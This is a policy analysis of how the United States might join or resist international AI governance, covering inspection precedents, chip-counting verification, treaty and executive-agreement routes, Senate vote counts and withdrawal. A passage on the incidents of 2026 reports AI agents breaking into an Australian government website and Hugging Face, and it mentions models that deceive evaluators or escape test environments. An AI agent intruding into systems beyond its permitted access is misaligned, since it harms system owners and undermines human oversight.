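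The two governments also disagreed about what should happen first. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the controls were working, and would share most of its knowledge in stages after ratification. Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed an international ban on atomic weapons. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the Soviets wanted this ban before serious negotiations on control because they thought the United States could use its monopoly to force other countries to accept its plan.

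Papers from Stalin's files show that the Soviet position shifted somewhat that autumn. Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* recounts that a Soviet scientific adviser, Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, warned his government that it seemed to oppose verification altogether. In November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies, but within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto. On 30 December the commission adopted Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, New York Herald Tribune, 1946). The Soviet veto in the Security Council then kept the plan from taking effect.

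Better wording would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan. Stalin had begun a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said decades later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up the bomb. The dispute over sequence could easily recur with AI. Washington would want inspections to work before it relaxed its chip restrictions, while Beijing would want the chips before it opened its data centres. In 1946 the United States wanted no veto over penalties, but a government that rejects "globalist regulation" would hardly give up its right to block UN penalties against itself.

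### Nuclear inspectors in the United States

American nuclear safeguards began as a way to reassure allies. During the negotiations on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, Japan and several European countries feared that inspections would expose their industrial secrets and put them at a disadvantage against American companies. In December 1967 President Johnson offered to admit IAEA inspectors to all American nuclear activities except those with "direct national security significance". According to the State Department history in *Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy Agency*, the offer helped persuade West Germany and Japan to accept the treaty.

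The resulting agreement took effect in 1980. The United States listed more than 200 sites, and the IAEA initially chose three for full inspection: two power reactors and a fuel factory. It chose so few partly because covering every eligible American and British site would have doubled its safeguards budget. The United States can take a site off the list if the site becomes relevant to national security, and it can move nuclear material from a listed site to a secret one.

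Inspectors have nevertheless seen sensitive technology. Between 1983 and 1985 they could make a limited number of unannounced visits to the centrifuge halls of an enrichment plant in Ohio. That access is an encouraging precedent for inspecting commercial data centres, although files are easier to steal than centrifuges.

In 1998 the United States signed an Additional Protocol, which gave IAEA inspectors more information and access. The State Department's *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (2002) told the Senate that the United States had "sole discretion" over the national security exclusion and had accepted no disarmament duties. In 2006 Congress added limits that are now in Title 22 of the U.S. Code. Inspectors may not visit any Defense or Energy Department site of direct national security significance, and American officials must accompany them everywhere. They may take environmental samples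 only if the president tells Congress that this is necessary to improve the IAEA's ability to find secret nuclear work in countries without nuclear weapons, and not just to set a good example.

These arrangements were never meant to check American compliance with a weapons limit, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty set none for the United States. A limit on frontier training would apply to American laboratories, so other countries would be much less willing to accept such a broad exclusion.

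### Chemical inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention binds the United States and required it to destroy its stockpile. International inspectors make routine visits to declared plants. Any member can also demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another country at short notice, and the convention bars that country from refusing.

American law, however, lets the president refuse. In the *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998*, Congress allowed the president to deny any inspection that might threaten national security. Other provisions protect companies:

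- An owner can refuse entry for any reason. The government must then get a warrant, and for a challenge inspection it must show a judge probable cause to believe that someone has broken the law.
- An FBI agent accompanies each inspection team.
- No laboratory abroad may analyse samples taken in the United States.
- Companies can claim compensation from the US government if inspectors leak their secrets. The United States must also impose sanctions for at least five years on a foreign government that knowingly helps with such a leak.

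The Congressional Research Service (2002) reported that supporters of the convention feared that blocking challenge inspections would break one of its basic premises and that other countries might copy the exception. No member has requested a challenge inspection, so the exception remains untested. The United States did carry out its main duty and finished destroying its declared stockpile in 2023 under international inspection. The law therefore did not stop the convention from working for weapons that the United States had declared, but it would matter far more if another country suspected the United States of hiding something.

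### What Washington accepted from Moscow

The United States has been more open to inspection when a rival offered the same access in return. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, Soviet inspectors kept a permanent watch at the gate of a rocket-motor plant in Utah, while Americans did the same at a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia. The New START treaty, which took effect in 2011, allowed each country up to 18 inspections a year at the other's nuclear bases. Inspectors counted missiles and warheads but did not learn how to build them.

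Counting chips at the gates of a data centre would be fairly similar to the inspections under New START. An administration that distrusts international agencies may also find it easier to defend American inspectors in China, and Chinese ones in the United States, than a UN inspectorate. But reciprocal access can end as soon as relations deteriorate. American inspectors lost access to Russian sites in 2020, Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

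### The terms Washington would probably ask for

Based on this record, a future administration willing to consider inspections would probably want most of the terms in the table. The last column shows what each term would mean if China had the same right.

| Likely American term | Precedent | If China had it too |
|---|---|---|
| Military and intelligence data centres stay closed, and each government decides which these are | Nuclear safeguards | China could move a forbidden training run to a military site |
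| The president can refuse a particular inspection | Chemical weapons law | China could refuse whenever American intelligence raised a suspicion |
| American officials escort inspectors, and sensitive data stay in the country | Nuclear and chemical inspections | Little harm, if both sides trust the measuring equipment |
| Companies can demand a warrant, and leaks bring compensation and sanctions | Chemical weapons law | Delays could give a cheat time to remove evidence |
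| Chip restrictions stay until inspections work | Baruch's stages | Not applicable: China is asking for the chips |

The exclusion for military sites is the most difficult. If it applied only to the United States, China would almost certainly refuse. If it applied to both countries, the treaty would have a large gap, especially because Beijing encourages civilian companies to work with its armed forces.

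Negotiators could narrow this gap by limiting how many chips each country keeps in closed sites. Inspectors would count the chips at the gates without going inside. By the earlier arithmetic, 1,000 H100s could reach MIRI's limit in a month, but would need about 20 months to train a model like GPT-4. A smaller allowance would slow a secret programme and give the other country more time to notice it. But the two militaries would probably want many times more than 1,000 chips. Harack and colleagues suggest research into data centres in containers, which inspectors could examine before an army moved them to a secret location. Monitoring would continue after the move, but no country has tried this with a rival.

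### Whether China could accept them

Chinese regulators can already inspect developers' training data and algorithms under rules for AI services offered to the public, according to The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*. A Chinese safety framework also lists models that deceive evaluators or escape from test environments as risks, but it is only guidance. Neither the rules nor the framework gives independent evaluators continuing access to a laboratory. There is little public evidence about what access Beijing would give foreigners.

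China accepts some international inspection. It belongs to the Chemical Weapons Convention and has a voluntary safeguards agreement with the IAEA. But it has long resisted nuclear arms control with the United States, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller, and it suspended arms control talks in July 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan. It could make a similar argument about AI, since it has much less computing power than the United States.

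A chip register would be particularly awkward for Beijing. It would reveal any chips that Chinese companies had obtained in breach of American export controls, and how many advanced chips China could make. Washington could use this information to tighten the controls. China would therefore probably ask for an amnesty for existing chips and relief from the controls, and Congress would be reluctant to agree to either.

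The two countries could more easily accept the same terms for incident reports and standard testing procedures, because neither would have to open its laboratories to the other. Counting chips at a few commercial data centres might come next, if each country opened the same number of sites. Even this would be a big step. VOA reports that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may already be close to the most the relationship can support.

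The United States could start work on verification without China's agreement or a treaty. It could pay for network devices and have American experts try to defeat them, or build a trial version of the neutral data centre with an ally. If the five-year estimate is right, work that began in 2027 would produce usable tools in about 2032. A president who took office in January 2029 and wanted to limit frontier training would need those tools by the end of a first term, and so would depend on decisions made by the Trump administration.

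## How the United States could join, and the votes each route needs

A president would not always need the Senate's approval to join an agreement on advanced AI. In *International Law and Agreements*, a guide written for Congress, Mulligan (2023) cites estimates that more than 90 per cent of America's international agreements have been executive agreements, which presidents make without the Senate's two-thirds vote. But an agreement made without Congress usually cannot impose new duties on American companies.

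Every route requires the president's agreement. The Supreme Court has said that only the president may negotiate treaties. The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, but they cannot take the United States into a UN regime while Trump refuses.

| Route | Who must agree | How long it can take | How a later president could get out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | President and two-thirds of the senators present | Months to decades | Give notice under the treaty's terms |
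| Agreement authorised by statute | President and a majority in each house, usually with 60 senators to end debate | A year or more | Give notice, though the domestic law stays until Congress repeals it |
| President's own agreement | President | It can take effect on signature | Give notice |
| Non-binding commitment | President | Days to months | Stop following it |
| Security Council decision | President, at least nine Council members and no veto | Days to months | Persuade the Council to cancel it |

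### A treaty approved by the Senate

Under Article II of the US Constitution, the president negotiates and signs a treaty and then sends it to the Senate. The Foreign Relations Committee holds hearings and drafts a resolution of "advice and consent", which includes any conditions. If two-thirds of the senators present vote for the resolution (67 if all 100 are present), the president may ratify the treaty but does not have to.

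A treaty could bind the United States to report AI incidents, follow a common standard for testing models, or limit how much computing power developers use for training. A cap on training compute would almost certainly have to be a treaty. The State Department chooses between a treaty and an executive agreement by asking, among other things, whether the agreement would create risks for the whole nation, affect state laws or need new legislation. A cap would at least create national risks and need new legislation. When the Senate approved several arms control treaties, it declared that it would consider militarily significant limits on American forces or weapons only as treaties. Many senators would probably see a cap on frontier models as such a limit, because the armed forces want to use the models too.

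Ratification can be slow. The United States ratified the Genocide Convention in 1988, 40 years after the UN General Assembly adopted it. But New START, the nuclear arms treaty with Russia, took eight months from signature to the Senate's vote. A pending treaty does not lapse when a new Senate takes office, so a president could submit one and wait for a more favourable Senate.

### The votes in the new Senate

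From January 2027 the Democrats will control 56 Senate seats and the Republicans 44 (CBS News, *Peltola wins Alaska 2026 Senate election*, 2026). The 56 include two senators who sit with the Democrats but don't belong to the party (Hanson, *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate election in final Democratic flip*, 2026). If all 56 supported an AI treaty, it would still need votes from 11 Republicans, a quarter of the party's senators. A treaty that every Republican supported would need 23 votes from the other side. Any 34 senators could block a treaty.

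Alaska's Senate seat was the last to be settled. The state certified Mary Peltola's victory on 23 November, and her opponents had until 3 December to contest it in court (Gooding, 2026, *Mary Peltola's Alaska senate election result Is certified*). She won by 12,521 votes, so a reversal looks very unlikely. If one happened, a treaty would need 12 Republican votes.

In the outgoing Senate, with 47 Democrats, the same treaty would have needed 20 Republican votes. The improvement is somewhat smaller than it looks, because the Democrats defeated some of the Republicans most likely to vote for the treaty. Susan Collins of Maine, who voted for New START in 2010 and the UN disability convention in 2012, lost her seat (Financial Express, *US midterm election results 2026*, 2026). Thirteen of the 42 Republican senators supported New START, but only eight of 47 supported the disability convention.

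A president taking office in January 2029 would also face a different Senate, because Americans will elect about a third of its members in November 2028.

### What decided earlier votes

| Agreement | Year | Senate vote | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1969 | 83–15 | Approved |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1997 | 74–26 | Approved |
| Resolution before the Kyoto climate conference | 1997 | 95–0 | Passed, without legal force |
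| Nuclear test-ban treaty | 1999 | 48–51 | Rejected |
| New START | 2010 | 71–26 | Approved |
| UN disability convention | 2012 | 61–38 | Five votes short |

The Senate's rejection of the nuclear test ban is the most worrying precedent for a cap on training. President Clinton saw that he would lose and asked the Senate to postpone the vote, but Republican leaders went ahead. Opponents doubted that monitors could detect small secret tests, and they feared that American warheads would become unreliable without testing. Senators could make similar arguments about AI, saying that China might hide a training run and that the United States might lose an important military technology.

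Five months before negotiators finished the Kyoto Protocol, the Senate passed a resolution warning Clinton not to sign any climate agreement that would seriously harm the American economy, or that limited rich countries' emissions without limiting developing countries' in the same period. His government signed the protocol anyway, but he never submitted it to the Senate. A similar resolution on AI could demand equal limits for China before talks began. This might help American negotiators, because they would know early which terms had no chance of Senate approval.

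The disability convention shows that a treaty can fail even if it requires little. It drew heavily on American law, and its UN committee can only make recommendations. Opponents still argued that it would threaten American sovereignty and parents' right to homeschool their children. Some also objected to voting on a treaty in the last weeks of an outgoing Congress. A modest UN treaty on AI incidents could meet the same resistance, especially if it had its own committee.

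Senators approved the Non-Proliferation Treaty partly because it required other countries to give up much more than the United States had to. The Democratic president Lyndon Johnson signed it, and his Republican successor, Richard Nixon, recommended it after the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia had delayed the vote. The Chemical Weapons Convention also had support from presidents of both parties, and twenty-nine Republican senators voted for it. The United States had already decided to destroy most of its chemical weapons, and American manufacturers wanted the country to join because the convention restricts trade in certain chemicals with non-members.

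New START restored inspections in Russia, which had stopped when an earlier treaty expired in 2009. To win Republican votes, President Obama also promised more than $80 billion over ten years for the factories and laboratories that maintain American nuclear weapons. An AI treaty might need a similar bargain, perhaps more money for military AI or for security at American AI laboratories. It would also be easier to win 11 Republican votes if a Republican president had signed the treaty or if American developers wanted it.

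### Conditions and implementing laws

The Senate can make its approval conditional. A reservation changes US obligations under a treaty, an understanding states how the United States interprets a provision, and a declaration sets out the Senate's views on policy. The Senate can also require the president to certify something or report to it regularly. According to Mulligan, a president who does not accept these conditions cannot ratify the treaty.

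The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids reservations, but the Senate still attached 28 conditions. Senators voted down another that would have made the United States wait for Russia to ratify first. For an AI treaty, senators would probably keep military data centres closed to inspectors and require the president to certify every year that China was complying. They might also insist on a new Senate vote before the treaty's institutions gained any new powers, which would address Kratsios's worry about "drift" but make the rules slow to update.

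A ratified treaty might not bind American companies on its own. ASIL's *International Agreements and U.S. Law* explains that American courts apply a treaty's provisions as domestic law only if they are "self-executing" or have been put into effect by an act such as a statute. A duty on developers to report incidents would almost certainly need a statute to define an incident and set penalties, so the treaty would depend on the House of Representatives as well as the Senate. Congress passed the law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention 18 months after the Senate approved the convention, and international inspections of American chemical companies did not begin until 2000. Congress can also override a treaty domestically by passing a later law, but the United States would then be violating its obligations to other countries.

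### An agreement authorised by statute

Congress can authorise a president to make an agreement in advance or approve one already signed. Both houses vote by simple majority, but most bills need 60 senators to end debate, according to The Rio Times' *Democrats Win Senate by Flipping Seven Seats* (2026). With 56 seats, the Democrats would need four Republicans instead of the 11 needed for a treaty. They would also need the president's signature, or two-thirds of both houses to override a veto.

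This route would suit incident reporting particularly well. The CLOUD Act of 2018 authorises agreements that let American and foreign investigators obtain data from companies in each other's countries. The government must certify that a partner protects people's rights, and Congress then has 180 days to object. Britain and Australia have such agreements. A similar law on AI could require developers to report incidents to a federal office, and could specify which foreign governments may receive the reports. Developers would still have to report to that office even if a later president cancelled the agreements.

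A statute could support a testing standard in the same way. American and European regulators already accept many of each other's inspections of drug factories, and Congress gave the American agency clear authority to do this in 2012. A law on AI could require tests before release and let a federal office accept results from approved evaluators abroad. American companies might welcome this if it spared them repeating tests in every market.

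Congress also set a precedent for a cap in 1972, when it approved by statute the interim SALT agreement with the Soviet Union, which froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. It asked that any later treaty not set lower limits for the United States than for the Soviet Union. Federal law still allows militarily significant limits on American weapons through either a treaty or new legislation. The Senate's declared preference for treaties would be the main obstacle to using legislation, since the courts have never said which agreements must be treaties. An appeals court refused to decide whether the North American trade agreement of 1992 had to be a treaty, because it considered the question political.

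### An agreement by the president alone

A "sole executive agreement" relies on the president's own constitutional powers and binds the United States under international law. The 1971 agreement with the Soviet Union on warnings of nuclear accidents took effect the day the two governments signed it, without a Senate vote. The planned AI incident channel with China could take the same form. The president could promise to share what the government knew, but could not use the agreement to make OpenAI report an escaped agent to the government.

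Existing laws may give the president some extra power. In 2023 President Biden issued an order under the Defense Production Act of 1950 that made AI developers report very large training runs and the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. A later president could restore it and share some of the information with other governments, but companies might challenge this use of the law in court.

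A president could not realistically cap training through an executive agreement alone. In 1952, during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills without permission from Congress. A company told to abandon a training run because of an executive agreement would probably bring a similar case. The president's position would be weakest if Congress had clearly opposed the agreement.

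Some lawyers think a president can also make an agreement without specific authority if existing law allows the government to carry it out and Congress has not objected. The Obama administration made similar arguments for the Paris Agreement and a convention on mercury. Critics say the Constitution requires a clearer source of authority. The argument might support an exchange of test results between government laboratories, but it would not support new duties for companies.

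### A non-binding commitment

Presidents can also make promises with no legal force, like Biden's 2024 statement with Xi on nuclear weapons. This route suits testing standards, because government institutes can agree on a set of tests and revise them as models improve. Companies could ignore the standards unless Congress made them compulsory or federal agencies refused to buy models that did not meet them.

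A December 2022 law requires the executive branch to report to Congress, and publish, non-binding instruments that could significantly affect foreign policy. It exempts those made under the authority of the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies. The State Department would probably have to report a written understanding with China on AI, but a Pentagon arrangement on human control of weapons could be exempt.

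The Iran nuclear agreement of 2015 shows how easily a president can abandon a non-binding commitment. Obama treated the agreement as non-binding and did not submit it to the Senate as a treaty. That September, 58 senators voted to end debate on a resolution opposing it, two fewer than they needed, so the agreement survived even though a majority of the Senate opposed it. Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018. A few days earlier, Mulligan (2018) had concluded in *Withdrawal from International Agreements* that if the agreement really was non-binding, neither American nor international law restricted his ability to leave. A non-binding cap on AI training would be just as easy to abandon, and China would know this when deciding what to give up in return.

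### A Security Council decision

The president could let the Security Council adopt a binding resolution, without a vote in Congress, by telling the American ambassador to vote for it or abstain. The UN Participation Act of 1945 also lets the president carry out economic sanctions that the Council orders, including limits on trade and communications. If the Council ordered members to cut off supplies to a group using AI for terrorism, for example, the president could apply the order without a new law. Congress would still have to pass a law to require American developers to report incidents.

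This route is a poor fit for a testing standard, which needs frequent technical changes, and a worse one for a cap on training. A president who agreed to a cap without asking the Senate would face a much bigger political fight than Obama did in 2016, when he took the nuclear test ban to the Council 17 years after the Senate had rejected it. Republican senators accused him of trying to bypass them, though the resolution that passed only urged states to ratify the treaty and refrain from testing.

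Congress can also defy the Council. In 1971 it ordered the government to allow imports of chrome from Rhodesia, a state ruled by its white minority and under a UN embargo that the United States had supported. A federal appeals court accepted that Congress had the power to break the country's UN obligations. Congress restored the embargo in 1977.

A binding Security Council decision would be the hardest commitment for a later president to cancel under international law. The Council would have to pass another resolution, which any other permanent member could veto. That difficulty would appeal to other governments but alarm many American voters. An expiry date would help, because the United States could then veto an extension. A five-year limit, for example, would outlast a single presidential term.

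### Leaving

The Constitution sets out how the United States makes treaties but not how it ends them. In practice, presidents often end them alone. When President Carter ended a defence treaty with Taiwan, senators sued him, and in 1979 the Supreme Court dismissed the case without deciding who had the power. President George W. Bush left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 after giving six months' notice. Congress has tried to slow withdrawals. A 2019 law required 120 days' notice before a withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed surveillance flights, but the Trump administration left in 2020 without complying.

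International law offers other countries slightly more protection. A state normally has to follow the treaty's own rules for leaving. If the treaty has none but the parties meant to allow withdrawal, the state must give 12 months' notice. The Paris Agreement's waiting periods kept the United States in until November 2020, more than three years after Trump said he would leave, but they could not make him pursue its climate target in the meantime.

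On 7 January 2026 Trump ordered the government to withdraw from 66 international organisations, including 31 UN entities (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations*, 2026). The full order, *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (Federal Register, 2026), defines withdrawal from UN entities as ending participation or funding as far as the law allows. It also says that the president is still reviewing further findings, so the list could grow.

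The secretary of state, Marco Rubio, called the organisations redundant, mismanaged and "captured by the interests of actors advancing their own agendas", according to The Record's *US announces withdrawal from dozens of international treaties*. The order did not cover the IAEA, the International Telecommunication Union or what the same article describes as the more important bodies for governing cyberspace. Verfassungsblog's *Retreating from Internationalism* (2026) found the order's practical effect hard to judge because the administration was already disengaging from some of the organisations.

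The list includes the UN Register of Conventional Arms, to which governments voluntarily report their weapons sales and purchases, so asking for very little may not be enough to keep the United States in a body. A voluntary UN register of AI incidents would be quite similar. The UN climate convention is also on the list, and lawyers disagree about whether a later president could rejoin it without another Senate vote.

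### Unpaid dues

The United States can also undermine a UN body without leaving it, by withholding dues. It owed the UN $4.26 billion on 30 September 2026, according to Legis1's *US Arrears to the UN Reach $4.26 Billion Amid Funding Cuts* (2026). It owed $2.95 billion of this for peacekeeping and $1.31 billion for the regular budget, which also covers the UN's work on AI. The regular-budget debt equals about 21 months of American dues at the 2026 rate.

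Secretary-General Guterres warned in 2026 that the UN faced "imminent financial collapse" (The Jerusalem Post, *US plans $725 million payment towards large UN debt*). The United States paid $725 million towards the regular budget and $102 million for peacekeeping in September (Business Standard, *India flags high unpaid UN dues, raises concern over 2026 liquidity crunch*, 2026). The total debt was still almost the same as in April because the peacekeeping debt had grown by about $700 million.

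Congress is also partly responsible for American debts to the UN. In 1994 it capped American payments for peacekeeping at 25 per cent of the budget, but the UN now charges 26.15 per cent, so debts build up even when an administration is willing to pay. For 2026 Congress withheld 10 per cent of the money for certain UN entities until the secretary of state reports progress on audits, whistleblower protection and other matters, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The United States and United Nations Reform* (2026). Congress usually approves lump sums and lets the executive branch divide them between UN bodies, so a president who disliked an AI agency could give it little or no American money without asking Congress.

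Financial pressure can also lead to a deal. In the late 1990s the United States owed the UN so much that it risked losing its vote in the General Assembly. Congress agreed to pay in return for reforms, and the UN reduced the American share of the regular budget from 25 to 22 per cent. Congress could support an AI agency on similar terms, making its payments depend on independent audits and good protection of company secrets.

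### What could survive a change of president

An agreement would last longest if its most important duties were also in an American statute that did not depend on US membership. A president could then stop sharing reports with other governments, but developers would still have to report incidents to the federal office. Only Congress could repeal that duty, and a bill to do so would normally need the votes of 60 senators to end debate. The president could still enforce the statute half-heartedly, so the statute should also let Congress or an independent inspector see the reports.

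Congress could also restrict withdrawal. In 2023 it barred presidents from leaving NATO without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or a new act of Congress. It is unclear whether the courts would enforce that law, but a similar restriction for an AI agreement would at least make a sudden exit legally risky. The restriction would be easier to pass for incident reporting than for a cap on training. For a cap, senators would probably demand a quick way out in case China cheated, like the clause in the Non-Proliferation Treaty that lets a country leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events endanger its supreme interests. An exit clause like that might win the necessary votes, but any president could then abandon the cap.

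An agency could protect itself from unpaid dues by charging for its services. The World Intellectual Property Organization, a UN agency, gets most of its income from fees for international patent and trademark applications. An AI testing body could similarly charge developers for certificates that let them sell in member countries. It would need strict rules on independence, because the companies paying the fees would want to pass the tests.

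Finally, a treaty should be able to operate without the United States. The nuclear test-ban treaty cannot take effect until 44 named countries, including the United States, have ratified it, so the Senate's rejection in 1999 helped keep it from taking effect anywhere. An AI treaty could instead take effect once a set number of countries had ratified it, regardless of which ones. If the United States joined and then left, the other members could keep exchanging reports and maintain the testing system until a later president wanted to rejoin.

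## What could change the American position

In March 2024 the United States persuaded the General Assembly to adopt its resolution on AI by consensus. In February 2026 only the United States and Paraguay voted against appointing the members of the UN's Scientific Panel. The American position could change again, most likely under a new president, as it did last time. A serious incident could also change it, although past shocks have led the United States to act alone about as often as to work through the UN. AI companies, Congress and voters all want more regulation than President Trump does, but mostly at the domestic level.

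### Why Washington changed its mind

President Biden's officials supported UN work on AI through non-binding texts, such as the two resolutions of 2024, but they did not offer to let a UN body inspect American developers.

In February 2025, a month after Trump took office, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that worrying about safety would not win the AI future, and the United States declined to sign the summit's declaration. American opposition at the UN grew more slowly. In August 2025, American diplomats still did not block the Panel or the Dialogue. The January 2026 order to leave 66 international organisations covered many bodies unrelated to AI, so hostility to the Panel looks like part of a wider retreat from the UN.

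Competition with China is a weaker explanation. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a model in January 2025 that came close to the best American ones, which strengthened the argument that the United States was in a race. But Biden's officials also worried about China and still worked through the UN.

A president could return to Biden's position within weeks, since voting for a UN recommendation does not require approval from Congress. Accepting inspections or limits on training would be new for either party. If a Democrat won in 2028, the United States would therefore probably vote for UN texts again, but the victory alone would not bring the country into a regime.

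### The incidents of 2026

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government website, and in July others broke into Hugging Face. Neither intrusion was nearly as serious as a disaster like Chernobyl.

Washington responded mostly with bilateral or voluntary measures: the incident channel with China, the White House Accord, and the instruction to OpenAI and Anthropic to let American testers clear new models before British testers saw them. At the UN, Trump and Kratsios rejected global governance within two days of the Scientific Panel's warning about the breach.

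It is hard to tell how much of this the incidents caused. American officials had begun discussing an AI channel with China before Trump's visit to Beijing in May, two months before the Hugging Face breach. The Accord's wording on unintended hacking is better evidence that the breach mattered.

### What earlier shocks produced

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive. The two governments agreed on a hotline the following June. In August they and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and the US Senate approved it in September by 80 votes to 19.

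This is the most encouraging precedent for people who expect an AI scare to produce an agreement. But the three governments had been negotiating a test ban since 1958, and the crisis did not settle their main dispute, which was over how many inspections the Soviet Union would allow. It led them to agree on the part of a ban they could check from a distance, and they left out underground tests because banning those would have required inspectors. President Kennedy also promised American military leaders that underground testing would continue. An AI crisis could similarly produce an agreement that requires governments to warn each other but leaves out any limit that would require access to laboratories.

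The attacks of 11 September 2001 had more mixed effects. The Security Council passed its resolution on terrorist financing within weeks, but Resolution 1540, on weapons of mass destruction, took until April 2004. President George W. Bush had asked for it in September 2003, and investigators had since exposed the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan's sales of nuclear technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. Both resolutions suited Washington because they mainly required other countries to pass laws the United States largely had already.

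In the same period Bush announced that the United States would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and in March 2003 he invaded Iraq without the Security Council's authorisation. He thus responded to the same attacks with both UN legislation and some of the most unilateral decisions of recent decades. He used the UN when he needed other governments to police their own territory, but bypassed it when it obstructed him.

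If the same logic applied to AI, the response would depend on who had caused the harm:

- If criminals used a freely available model to attack American hospitals, Washington would need police in many countries to cooperate and might ask for something like Resolution 1540.
- If the attack came from a Chinese company's agent, sanctions and tighter chip controls would be more likely.
- If an American company's agent harmed Americans, Congress would come under pressure to regulate at home.
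- If it harmed only foreigners, most of the pressure would come from abroad, as it did after the Australian intrusion.

A very large disaster could even make a UN regime harder to establish. A president who decided that frontier models were too dangerous for private companies might put the laboratories under military control, and the United States has always kept international inspectors out of its most sensitive military sites.

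### What the companies want

Leaders of frontier companies have called for a slowdown so that government regulation can catch up, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). At the Security Council in September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that managing the risks was "bigger than any one company" (Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*). *AI CEOs Warn UN Security Council of Humanity-Level Risks* (Swartz, 2026) reports that Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman both considered voluntary industry restraint insufficient.

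OpenAI's record gives reason for caution about relying on AI companies to support regulation. In 2023 it suggested that superintelligence would eventually need an international authority like the IAEA, and Altman recommended that Congress create an agency to license powerful models. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous, and OpenAI asked the White House for protection from state AI laws. Anthropic has supported regulation more consistently. In 2025 it opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws and supported California's law on frontier models.

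Employees at the laboratories have added pressure with an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They have less power than their bosses, but they can tell Congress what happens inside.

The industry also funds opposition to regulation. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political fund that can spend unlimited sums on elections), started in 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. OpenAI's chief executive could therefore be asking senators for rules while its president helps fund campaigns against candidates who write them. Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026), summarising an article by the technology journalist Casey Newton, reports that pro-AI super PACs got almost nothing for their spending in the November 2026 elections.

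The strongest evidence that companies can change American policy comes from the ozone negotiations. American manufacturers spent years opposing limits on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main ozone-depleting chemicals. In September 1986 their trade group accepted the need for international limits, and DuPont, the largest producer, soon followed. Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol a year later. The companies' reasons were partly commercial. An environmental group had sued to force the US government to regulate CFCs, so manufacturers faced strict American rules that would not apply to their European competitors. DuPont also knew its substitutes would cost more than CFCs, so customers would buy them only if governments restricted CFCs.

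AI developers now face some of the same pressure. California and New York have passed laws on frontier models, and an international testing standard would bind Chinese competitors as well. But the companies can instead ask Congress for a mild federal law that overrides the state laws, which would be less burdensome than a treaty. The comparison also fails for a cap on training, because a developer that stopped building frontier models would have no substitute to sell. Companies are therefore much more likely to help win American support for testing and incident reports than for limits on development.

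### Congress after the elections

The Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. By the next day, the Associated Press had reported that at least seven Republican Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts had changed hands (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*).

AI was an issue in some of these races, mostly because of data centres. Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat in Ohio after calling his opponent "the face of data centers", and Gina Hinojosa became governor-elect of Texas after promising an immediate moratorium on new ones. Newsroom America counts at least 38 jurisdictions where voters approved bans or restrictions, but Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* notes that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio and that some only added an approval or zoning requirement. The House Democratic leader,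 Hakeem Jeffries, explained the result by saying "We won on affordability" (Bangladesh Chronicle's *US midterm results*).

The elections gave Democrats control of committees and the power to demand documents and testimony (Bracy, 2026, *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny*), but not a mandate for a UN regime. Senator Ed Markey joked about how many subpoenas his party would issue. Representative Greg Casar, who leads the progressive Democrats in the House, saw the results as the first sign of a "much bigger AI earthquake". Hearings could establish when OpenAI and the government learned of the Australian intrusion, and whether anyone considered telling Australia.

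New laws will be harder. Trump keeps his veto (Revell, 2026, *How Democrats' midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*), and on election night he promised to use it on anything the Democrats passed (Axadle, *Democrats win the US House, taking full control of Congress*). Shakeel Hashim of the AI newsletter Transformer is more optimistic, predicting that a bill on frontier models will pass in early 2027 and that Trump might sign it.

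Some Republicans would probably support a law regulating advanced AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from Trump's budget bill. That September the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would make developers submit advanced models to the Energy Department for evaluation before release. If it does not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, they would have to reintroduce it. Other Republicans, including Ted Cruz of Texas, want light regulation so that American companies can outpace Chinese ones.

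The Republicans most suspicious of AI companies also tend to be suspicious of the UN. In October 2025 the conservative commentators Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck joined Susan Rice, a former national security adviser to President Obama, in signing a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe and the public supported it (Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*). Bannon has spent years attacking "globalists", and a coalition that includes him might pass a domestic law and then split over a treaty.

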